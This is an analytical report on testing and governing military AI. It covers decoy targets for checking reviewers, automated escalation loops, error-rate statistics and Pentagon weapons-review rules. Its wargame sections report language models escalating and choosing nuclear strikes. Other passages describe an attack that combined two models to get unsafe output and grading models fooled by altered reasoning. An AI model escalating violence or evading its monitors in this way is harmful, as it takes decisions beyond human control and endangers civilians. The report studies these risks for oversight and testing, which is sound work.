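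Even with the label hidden, a reviewer knows that any site in the queue is a suspected target. Mixing in sites known to be civilian would remove that clue and let a force measure whether its reviewers are paying attention. Airports already do something similar by projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage. The false targets should resemble realistic mistakes, such as a clinic with an old military label, because an obvious hospital would test very little. Small Wars Journal recommends a related form of training, in which the AI gives operators plausible but flawed advice.

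Seeding a list with false targets to test reviewers must not create a new danger. The system should keep the false targets in a separate file with no connection to weapons, and remove them automatically before a list leaves the review stage. An evaluator should test these safeguards before anything else. A false target could be a real clinic that a reviewer approves by mistake, so it is safer to start with exercises and copied lists than with live operations.

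Measuring the catch rate requires a reasonable number of seeds. If reviewers catch 14 of 20, the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 60–79%. Adding 100 seeds to a list of 1,000 increases the workload by a tenth, but it also makes errors less rare, which may keep reviewers more alert.

The same method can show how much time reviewers need for each target. A force could run exercises at 20, 10 and 3 minutes per target and compare how many seeds reviewers catch and how many sound targets they wrongly refuse. If they catch 80% of the seeds at 20 minutes, 75% at 10 and 30% at 3, the force could defend a minimum of 10 minutes but not 3. Commanders would then know how many targets their staff can check in a day before they decide how many to strike.

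## Fast exchanges between automated systems

Human review slows a war as well as individual strikes, which gives each side time to ask what the other meant. If both sides automate their responses, that time can disappear. The systems may then produce an exchange that neither government wanted, even if each one works exactly as its designers intended.

### How one signal becomes an exchange

Suppose a warship from one country is watching a patrol drone from another. The ship's radar switches from searching to tracking, which is routine but also a step towards firing. Both sides have programmed their systems to respond automatically.

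| Time | Event | Rule behind it | How it looks to the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Ship's radar tracks the drone | Track anything within 20 km | Preparation to fire |
| 1 s | Drone jams the radar | Jam any radar that tracks the drone | Cover for an attack |
| 4 s | Ship shoots down the drone | Destroy the source of any jamming | An unprovoked attack |
| 25 s | Shore battery fires at the ship | Hit whatever destroys a friendly aircraft | The start of a war |

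Each of these rules is defensible on its own, nothing has malfunctioned, and each side could honestly report that the other acted first. An officer who phoned headquarters when the jamming began would probably still be explaining the problem when the shore battery fired.

Whether such a loop grows or fades depends on how strongly each side responds. If side A answers every action with one *a* times as strong, and side B with one *b* times as strong, each full round multiplies the violence by *ab*. If *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 0.8, the violence grows by 20% a round, even though B responds with less force than it receives. After ten rounds, which take 40 seconds at four seconds each, the violence is about six times as great. If *b* were 0.6, *ab* would be 0.9 and the exchange would die out.

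This model treats violence as a single number and leaves out the fact that ships run out of missiles. Still, A's engineers can measure only *a*, because the other side keeps *b* secret, so neither side can find out whether the pair is stable by testing its own system.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented loop of this kind happened on the US stock market. According to *Crash Cart*, a statement by one of the market's regulators (Chilton, 2010), a firm wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth over $4 billion. These contracts are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the firm's program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The rule made some sense, because a busy market can usually absorb more sales.

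But high volume doesn't always mean that many people want to buy. High-frequency trading programs bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. At the worst point they passed around about 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, according to the official timeline quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The selling program counted this as volume and sold faster. In a simplified version of the loop, the program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. If every contract it sold changed hands more than 11 times within a minute (1 divided by 0.09), its own sales would make it sell even more in the next.

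The E-mini fell 5% in four and a half minutes. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. The selling program was also operating as usual.

At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause let people enter and change orders and led to the recovery. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but FOW also reports that selling pressure eased and prices stabilised after the pause. The pause covered only the futures, and some shares later traded for a penny.

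The selling program was only part of the cause. It sold about 35,000 of the 80,000 contracts that long-term sellers sold in the 13 minutes before the pause, and bad news from Europe had already made traders nervous. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders to move prices, though how much he contributed that day is disputed. Similarly, a third party that wanted two countries to fight could feed false signals to their military systems.

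### Where markets and battlefields differ

A stock exchange receives every order from buyers and sellers and can halt all trading at once. After the flash crash, regulators added halts for individual shares and updated the market-wide ones, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. No equivalent body can halt fighting between two navies, and nobody can reverse the sinking of a ship. For this reason, CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, warned that a "flash war" would be far worse than a flash crash.

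When trading is halted, the market tends to recover because low prices attract buyers. A pause in fighting may instead favour whichever side reloads faster, which gives the other side a reason to keep fighting.

In other respects the comparison exaggerates the danger. Trading programs act in milliseconds, while ships and missiles take minutes or hours to arrive. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez, Paul Scharre says AI will probably spread fastest and most dangerously in cyberwarfare, which already moves at machine speed, whereas logistics slow physical war. Jamming and missile defence are also fast enough for the comparison to be useful, but tank battles mostly are not.

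At slower speeds a person can act as the circuit breaker. Defense One (2015) contrasts the flash crash with a false alarm in 1983, when the Soviet warning system Oko reported American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to think, unlike the ship's crew described in the table. He thought something was wrong and did not alert his superiors.

There is no public record of an exchange between two states' automated systems leading to war. Most of the evidence about how this might happen comes from games.

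### RAND's wargame

RAND's 2020 wargame was set in a future in which China dominated East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance its power, and all sides had autonomous forces. In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans. After the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations, sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan then sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China responded with a large missile attack on their fleets, which caused casualties and forced them to withdraw.

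In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, says that "the machines escalated in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage". According to RAND's summary, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. But blockades and submarine hunts take days, and the American and Japanese players decided to sink the submarine themselves. In this account, speed seems to have mattered less than two other problems. The Americans couldn't tell what the AI's blockade was meant to achieve, and destroying uncrewed ships and aircraft seemed a low-risk step until the other side responded by killing people.

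The study concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are exposed to attack. The United States and Japan were closer to the first arrangement, which left them reacting to China's moves. A force that keeps people in charge may therefore lose the initiative.

This was one game with imaginary technology. It is good evidence that such a sequence is possible, but it is not a basis for estimating how likely it is.

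### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put copies of one language model in charge of eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The team ran ten simulations for each of five models in each of three situations: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

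All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. In some runs, the team's escalation score rose by more than half in a single turn, with no predictable pattern. Nuclear strikes were rare as a share of actions. They made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral scenario, but with eight countries acting every day, that averaged 1.2 strikes per simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear strikes for about 7% of its actions, though companies do not deploy models in that state.

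*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in longer duels. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once.

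The other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more violent one. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the game turned them into all-out war. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Only the model whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident, so opponents could not tell accidents from deliberate attacks, which reproduces the ambiguous signal at the start of the loop.

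The models were also poor at ending a loop. None chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

### How much depends on the prompt

Two studies from August 2026 come closest to a replication, and they show how much the set-up matters. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 expert-written scenarios. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model played adviser to a real nuclear-armed state and picked one of five options. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the last move of a game they were told to win, against an opponent that could not retaliate. The prompt deliberately left out civilians and ethics. All three studies tested GPT-5.2.

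| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a state through a long crisis | Tactical use or worse in 64% of its games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one option for a real state | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent, in English | Make the winning move in a board game | 100% of runs |

The first two rows differ partly because they count different things. Payne's games contained about 31 decisions each, so if every decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of the games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably reflects the pressure in Payne's scenarios. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, though the deadline games also had different storylines.

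Small changes in wording can matter as much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of Touchent's English runs when it was already winning, and in none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to write out all its reasoning in English raised the English rate to 93%. A single launch rate is therefore a poor guide to a model's behavior unless the prompt resembles the one a military would use.

The finding that models answer inconsistently is better supported, because Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times and shuffled the options. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others.

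None of these games reproduces a real military operation, because a model that picks from a menu can't call an ally, wait for better intelligence or ask the other side what it meant. No government is known to let a language model order an attack by itself, so the results are more relevant to the advice commanders receive than to what would happen in a war.

People escalate too, as they did in RAND's game. Rivera and colleagues write that people tend to be more cautious in similar wargames, but those were different games from the one the models played. A 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts in the same US–China crisis, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players, so their rates can't show that people would have done better. People clearly have more time to decide, at least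 when the systems around them allow it.

### Limits, pauses and agreements

Either side can end a loop of automated attacks and responses by not responding, whereas a market halt needs a third party to impose it. The side that stops must absorb a blow that may turn out to be the start of a real attack. The least risky way to do this is to automate defence and leave retaliation to people. A ship's system can shoot down incoming missiles automatically but wait for an officer's approval before firing at whatever launched them. In the table, applying this rule to the shore battery would have stopped the exchange after one drone was lost.

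Limits on area, time and number of shots have a similar effect, and some already exist. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get operator input. This is national policy, so the government can change it. Internationally, the 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines requires drifting mines to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control. States have broken this rule, but it shows that they can agree on a technical limit for weapons nobody is controlling.

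Holding fire when the link fails is harder to accept, because an enemy could then disarm a weapon by jamming it. As a compromise, the same directive bars weapons that rely on a person to choose targets from picking new ones if they lose contact. Commanders should also make sure that a lost link never switches a system to a more aggressive mode, since jamming is one of the ambiguous signals that can start a loop.

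Hotlines exist between Washington and Moscow, and between the American and Chinese defence ministries. They are too slow for the first minute of an exchange but could keep it from reaching a second hour, if the other side answers. In February 2023 China declined a call from the US defence secretary after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. A pause can prevent escalation even without a call. In March 2022 a maintenance error caused India to launch an unarmed cruise missile, which crashed in Pakistan. India took two days to admit it publicly, and Pakistan did not retaliate. An automatic rule to fire back might have started a war between the two nuclear powers.

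The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea sets rules for encounters and bans mock attacks on each other's ships. A 2023 American-led declaration on military AI calls for the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways, but it is not binding, and China and Russia have not joined. No binding treaty sets limits specifically for autonomous weapons, despite UN talks that began in 2014.

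Agreements about the software itself would be hard to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Rules about visible behaviour, such as how close an uncrewed aircraft may fly to a warship, look more promising because each side can see whether the other is following them.

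The broadest commitment concerns nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use them, according to Jensen and colleagues. These statements don't cover the advice behind the decision, so a president could keep to them while choosing from options written by a model. In that study, 8% to 22% of the models' answers on escalation recommended nuclear threats.

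An evaluator can test for loops without knowing the enemy's settings by running the system in simulation against a range of opponents, including a copy of itself and one that responds more harshly than expected. The evaluator should inject a single false signal, such as a radar lock that never happened, and record how many shots each side fires before a person has a real chance to stop the exchange. If that number is higher than the commander would accept after a misunderstanding, the system needs a lower limit on shots or a longer wait before it may respond.

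## Testing a system before it is used

Simulation can show whether two automated systems would provoke each other, but most testing estimates how often a system will be wrong in the job it is given. A force that chooses an acceptable error rate only after running the trials will be tempted to accept whatever rate it got.

| Step | What it should produce |
|---|---|
| 1. State the task and conditions | A written definition of failure, and of where and how the system will be used |
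| 2. Set the tolerable error | A limit for each kind of error, chosen before anyone sees results |
| 3. Test the model alone | Error rates for each condition, on data the developers have never seen |
| 4. Test it with its operators | Error rates for the whole team, at wartime pace |
| 5. Test it in the field against people trying to defeat it | A list of the ways they succeeded |
| 6. Test again after each update | Evidence about the version actually in use |

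### The task and its conditions

The claim that a system "finds missile launchers" is too vague to test. A testable claim might specify wheeled launchers, in daylight video from one type of drone, over farmland, for an analyst who has five minutes to check each one. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. Their definition of failure covers forbidden actions as well as wrong answers, so software that finds the right launcher by opening a database it had no permission to use has failed. Referring a case to a person when there isn't enough evidence for an answer counts as a success, but testers should also measure how often the system does this, because a system that refers every case is useless.

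The usual military scale of technical maturity, which runs from 1 for basic principles to 9 for a system proven in operations, leaves much of this out. Browne and Bailey propose adding five requirements for AI, including suitable data and operators who understand the system's limits. A system would have to meet all five.

### How well people do the same task

A system should be judged against people who have the same images and the same time, and their record leaves room for improvement. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a study by the American research organisation CNA, attributes half of the civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. Crootof quotes this figure and links it to more than 2,000 incidents, but the study gives "about 2,000" as the total CNA had analysed across several wars, not the number in Afghanistan alone.

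The Afghan research began in 2009, when CNA led a military team that examined incidents during the war. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which Lewis also wrote, explains that reliable casualty figures exist only from 2009, the eighth year of the war. It lists misidentification among nine main lessons. An earlier CNA text, from 2018, gives the same figure of one half as a share of casualties instead of incidents. The two shares can differ a lot, because one air strike may kill dozens of people and a shooting at a checkpoint only one.

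In about half the incidents, US forces had attacked the civilians themselves, mistaking them for the enemy. The forces had previously assumed that civilians died when they were close to a valid target. Lewis and Ilachinski divide these mistakes into two kinds. In a misperception, someone looks or acts in a way that seems threatening. In a misassociation, correct information about a real target is applied to the wrong person or vehicle, for example when a drone crew loses a fighter's car in traffic and follows a similar one. A test that uses only still pictures would measure misperceptions but not misassociations.

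The finding that half of all incidents began with a misidentification doesn't show how often people misidentify a target, though. Suppose ten incidents harmed civilians and five of them began with a misidentification. People misidentified the target in 0.5% of strikes if there were 1,000 strikes, but in 5% if there were 100. The finding does help to estimate what software could achieve. A tool that prevented half of all misidentifications and changed nothing else would reduce incidents by a quarter.

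A force therefore has to measure its own analysts' error rate as a baseline. It can give the same recorded cases to its analysts and to the software, then count the cases that only one of them got wrong. Suppose the software alone was wrong in 10 cases and the analysts alone in 30. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 450 such tests.

The software should get no hidden help during the comparison. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, points out that self-driving car companies rely on remote staff to interpret scenes or take control. The cars' safety records therefore depend partly on the work of those staff.

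### Why a low error rate may not be low enough

An error rate has to be multiplied by use. Suppose each strike has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the wrong thing, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in *N* strikes is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)ᴺ

If each strike had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, independent of the others, the chance of at least one wrong strike in 1,000 would be 63%. At the average pace of the Iran campaign, about 342 targets a day, there would be a 29% chance of at least one wrong strike each day. Over all 13,000 targets, the expected number of wrong strikes would be 13.

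Commanders can also start with the risk they would accept and work out the error rate it requires. If they want no more than a 5% chance of at least one wrong strike in 1,000, the error rate can be no higher than about 1 in 19,500.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Pan and colleagues suggest multiplying the probability of a failure by its average severity. This is a reasonable way to rank risks, but the average can hide a rare disaster among many trivial failures. A missile that hits an empty shed and one that hits a full school need separate error limits. The limit should also depend on what the software controls. Browne and Bailey ask whether a 5% error rate would be tolerable, and their answer depends on whether the system controls a lethal weapon or only makes recommendations. Wallin (2025), of CNAS, notes that failures of uncrewed systems pose a different risk to human life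 from failures of crewed ones. A force might accept more crashes from a drone because nobody is aboard, but the lack of a crew is no reason to accept more errors about people on the ground.

### The rule of three

Once the limit is set, testers can work out how many trials they need. Suppose a model completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make the clean run only 5% likely:

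(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, testers need about 3,000 trials with no failures to show that a model fails less than once in 1,000 trials. For the limit of 1 in 19,500, they would need about 58,000.

A few failures do not make the test impossible, but they make it longer.

| Failures | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
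|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 7,800 |

Testers should choose a row before they start. If they extend the test each time the model fails, a bad model gets several chances to pass.

At 95% confidence, a bad model can still pass by luck. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. If a company submits ten such models, the chance that at least one passes is 40%, so the test report should list every attempt. A good model can also fail the test by chance. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials.

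Each kind of error needs its own trials. Testers can use three thousand pictures of lorries to measure how often the software mistakes a lorry for a launcher, but they need pictures of launchers to measure how many it misses.

### Similar trials and adaptive enemies

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, and test data often isn't. Say the 3,000 pictures come from 30 flights, with 100 from each. Pictures from one flight share the same light, camera and landscape. In the extreme case, the model gets either all or none of a flight's pictures right, so the test effectively has 30 trials. The upper bound is then about 10%, instead of the 0.1% calculated from 3,000 independent pictures. Real data usually falls between this extreme and full independence, so counting flights or sites instead of pictures is the cautious choice.

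Pan and colleagues found a related problem in public records of self-driving cars. They examined 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when test cars in California left self-driving mode. The rate per mile at which Waymo's cars did so appeared to fall by about 2% a month. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. After allowing for this extra variation, the team could no longer distinguish the fall from no change.

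The rule of three also assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases, and an enemy can break that assumption. Suppose DARPA's person detector had passed 3,000 varied trials with people walking normally. The rule would have put its miss rate below 0.1%, yet the detector would still have missed all eight Marines who somersaulted or hid. Ordinary trials are also unlikely to reveal a hidden trigger. An enemy who finds one trick that works can use it every time, so testers should report successful tricks separately rather than averaging them into the error rate.

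Testers can find more failures per day by making the trials harder. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to do this: running the system through many more cycles, feeding it corrupted or misleading inputs, and worsening conditions such as the weather. However, the failure rate in these trials is not the rate to expect in ordinary use.

### Testing the whole team

A model that passes tests on its own may still perform badly when it works with people. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a way to find the weak points before anyone builds the system. Analysts draw a diagram of what the person and the software each do, and mark every point where one passes information to the other. They ask how each exchange could go wrong, then trace the causes and effects through the rest of the diagram.

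In one worked example, software at an imaginary airport recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. If the recommendation keeps changing or takes too long to understand, the controller might start ignoring the software, or follow it without understanding why. A test of the software alone could miss both problems, since every recommendation might be correct when it appeared.

Several of their questions apply to targeting software. Does the same input always produce the same answer? Does a tiny change in input produce a large change in output? Does performance decline gradually or suddenly near the edge of the intended conditions? To check the second, a tester could blur one image slightly and see whether the top two targets swap places.

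The trial should use the staff who will operate the system, at the pace they will face. Suppose analysts working alone make 15 errors in 1,000 cases and the software alone makes 20. When the analysts review the software's output, they catch 14 of its errors but add four by overruling correct answers, which leaves 10, fewer than either makes alone. At twice the pace, the analysts catch only six and again add four, so 18 errors remain, and the force would have done better without the software. That comparison assumes analysts working alone would still make only 15 errors at the faster pace, which testers should also check.

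### Simulation and live trials

Simulators can cheaply run thousands of dangerous or rare situations and change one detail at a time, but they contain only what someone has thought to put in them. Cummings shows why this matters with figures on self-driving cars in California in 2023. The example comes from cars because US regulators require car companies to report crashes, while armed forces seldom publish their failures.

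| Type of crash | Share | Foreseen in development |
|---|---|---|
| Car brakes, possibly for an obstacle that isn't there, and is hit from behind | 50% | No |
| Car handles someone else's unexpected action badly | 33% | No |
| Car misses an obstacle | 10% | Yes |
| Car sees correctly but plans badly | 7% | Yes |

By this account, 83% of the crashes were of types that developers discovered only on real roads. In one of them, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise self-driving car. The car braked but still hit her, then failed to detect that she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it moved to the kerb. Developers could have tested for this in a simulator only if someone had thought of it beforehand.

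The shares don't measure how often the cars crashed, and some of the supposed false detections may have been sensible braking. Cummings is also reasoning by analogy from cars to targeting systems, which do different jobs. Even so, the cases are strong evidence that developers cannot prepare an AI system for use by simulation alone. Cummings wants governments to jointly fund physical test ranges and share the results.

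Test ranges, however, can't host enough flights to find rare faults reliably. A fault that appears once in 1,000 flights has about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 live flights. By the rule of three, testers would need about 3,000 flights for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Car companies found unexpected faults by driving huge distances on public roads, but no force can fly a new weapon that much before using it.

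Forces therefore need simulation as well, and live trials can show how far to trust it. Before each trial, testers should write down the simulator's prediction. If it predicts that the software will miss 2% of vehicles, 200 live approaches should produce about four misses. Fifteen misses would almost certainly mean the simulator leaves out something important, and its other results for those conditions would be suspect too.

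Live trials should include opponents. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for testing in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action", according to the National Academies. An article in Small Wars Journal proposes opposing teams of data scientists, planners, electronic warfare specialists and liaison officers from allied forces. The teams would have the authority to block a system, and tests would include allied and captured vehicles, damaged sensors and lost communications. The article acknowledges that such varied test data is slow and expensive to build. Building it will be even harder for test offices that have lost staff.

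### Language models and agents

A language model can answer the same task differently each time, so one correct answer is little evidence that it is reliable. Pan and colleagues recommend running each task several times and counting the tasks on which every run succeeds. Suppose a model averages 90% and testers give it each task eight times. If its failures are random, it will get all eight runs right on only 43% of tasks. If it always fails the same 10% of tasks, it will get all eight right on the other 90%, and the force can identify the tasks it fails and avoid using it for them.

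Agents are harder to test. An agent is a system built around a language model that plans its own steps, chooses its sources and operates other software. It may also store information from earlier work or give tasks to other agents. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use agents to search intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing".

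Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, question how much such a promise can achieve. They examined 240 test practices from public documents, mostly American, British and NATO. The practices rest on eight assumptions, which fall into four groups, and all eight are less reliable for AI agents.

| What testers assume | What an agent does |
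|---|---|
| They can define its actions, inputs and connections in advance | Chooses sources and combines tools while it works |
| Its behaviour, its goal and the value of old results stay stable | Builds up memory, changes priorities and lets early choices affect later ones |
| Parts that work separately will work together | Exchanges free text with other agents |
| A person can supervise it | May act faster than the person can follow |

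Testers usually sort cases into categories and try one from each. But an agent might propose moving a maintenance unit between two rear areas, or moving the unit that protects the main attack, one hour before the attack begins. Both proposals are unit transfers, so the testers might try only the harmless one.

Testing can also miss changes caused by an agent's memory. An agent that tracks nearby ships may pass its own guesses to the next watch along with real observations. Its behaviour can then change without a new software version to prompt the force to test it again.

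Agents can also be less safe together than alone. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two models and obtained unsafe output 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for either model alone. Because the attacker combined the models on purpose, the result does not predict how a military system would behave, but it does show that testing each part separately is not enough.

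Some developers use a second language model to grade an agent's work, because people cannot read thousands of long records. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the grading model's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They consider such models better suited to sorting cases for human review than to certifying a system.

The proposed remedy is to make narrower claims. Nobody can show that an agent "supports operational planning safely", but testers have a better chance of showing that it reads three named data feeds, proposes fuel deliveries and cannot edit the target list. Separate software can enforce the ban on editing by blocking forbidden actions before they happen. Testers would check each step the agent takes as well as its final answer, and measure how much its results vary from run to run.

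The paper analyses documents and a dozen interviews but reports no tests of agents. It leaves open how to test whether a person can effectively supervise one. It acknowledges that secret programmes may have better methods, but its central argument does not depend on whether they do. A test result supports a decision only if the tested system resembles the one in use, and agents change as they are used.

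### Testing again after an update

Test results apply only to the exact version of the system that was tested. Pan and colleagues propose recording every change to a model, its instructions, its data sources or its tools, and retesting whatever the change could affect. Testers should not pool trials of an old version with trials of a new one. If 3,000 trials take three months and the supplier updates the model every month, the force will never have a complete test of the version it is using. It then has to slow the updates or rely on a weaker claim about the system.

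When recognition software is updated, testers can save time by running the same recorded images through the old and new versions. If the output changes for only 300 of 10,000 images, people can examine all 300. This shows what the update improved or damaged, but it won't reveal errors that both versions make. Developers must not see the images, because they could then tune the model to pass the test.

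An agent with a memory needs further checks even if no one updates it. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the agent from when it passed its tests, and periodically giving the same inputs to the copy and the agent in use. The more their responses differ, the less the old test results apply. A force can decide in advance how large a difference will cancel the approval, and who must act when that happens.

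### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and another before fielding.

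One of the main questions in a legal review is whether forces can direct the weapon at a specific military target. The answer for a rifle depends mostly on its design, but for recognition software it also depends on where forces use it. If testers report error rates for each condition, a lawyer can approve a model for use in deserts, for example, but not in towns. The lawyer should also exclude any condition that has no test results.

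The law sets no permitted error rate, so a figure of 1 in 1,000 cannot by itself establish that a system is lawful. The lawyer reviewing the system also needs to know what the errors were, because mistaking ten rocks for targets raises different concerns from mistaking ten ambulances for targets. The test report should state how many trials were independent, how opponents defeated the system, and how well the operators caught its mistakes. Even a favourable review cannot establish that a particular strike will be proportionate, because that depends on who is near the target that day.

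Updates complicate legal reviews of weapons. The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews says that states should review existing weapons when they modify them in ways that alter their function. Retraining can change what a system attacks without changing its hardware. A practical solution is to limit the legal approval to the tested version and conditions, and to send the lawyer the results of every retest.

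The treaty's wording leaves room for dispute about whether software that only proposes targets needs a review. If a state reviews the missile but not the software, its lawyers could approve a very accurate weapon without seeing how often the software proposes the wrong building.

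## Deciding to field a system that is not fully tested

Commanders often want a system before testers have finished testing it. The official who decides whether to field it may have 500 error-free trials when 3,000 are needed to show that it meets the agreed error limit, while a general insists that troops are dying without the system. In the United States, who makes the decision depends largely on whether the software counts as a weapon.

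### Directive 3000.09 step by step

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requires senior officials to approve the riskier weapons, but it doesn't ban any kind of autonomous weapon.

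| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a weapon system? | Next question | The directive does not apply |
| Can it select and engage targets without further human action? | Next question | No senior approval, though the testing rules apply |
| Will forces use it only for an exempt purpose? | No senior approval, though the testing rules apply | Next question |
| Does an earlier approval cover a version that is not substantially different? | No new approval | Approval before development and again before fielding |

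The purposes exempt from senior approval are mostly defensive. A weapon that protects a base, a ship or an uncrewed vehicle from sudden or massed attack is exempt if an operator supervises it and it targets objects rather than people. The Patriot missile system would probably qualify, although it killed three allied airmen in 2003.

A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or a specific group that an operator has selected, such as a formation of tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what the operator selected.

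A change of settings can also move a weapon between the semi-autonomous and autonomous categories. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still made the final decision to attack. The directive forbids commanders to use a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one without specific approval, even if the hardware stays the same.

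A weapon that needs senior approval goes through two reviews. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design, the risks to people and objects that are not targets, and the plans for testing. Before fielding, the same officials review the weapon again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering on the panel. They must verify that testers tried the weapon in realistic conditions, that operators understand its limits, that someone will monitor it in use, and that developers can reprogram it quickly if it acts in unintended ways. Each stage includes a legal review.

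The directive tells developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" but sets no maximum error rate, so the officials decide what is acceptable. It defines fielding more strictly, as any operational use, so a force can't avoid the review by calling a weapon a prototype. But the definition excludes experiments, and a unit that tried out a new drone on real enemy troops could claim to be running an experiment.

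In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews. The waiver does not cover the separate section that requires testing, so the weapon must still be tested, but no senior official has to confirm that it was before troops use it. The text sets no expiry date for a waiver and doesn't require anyone to report it.

Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. Later that year, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many weapons officials have approved, rejected or given waivers.

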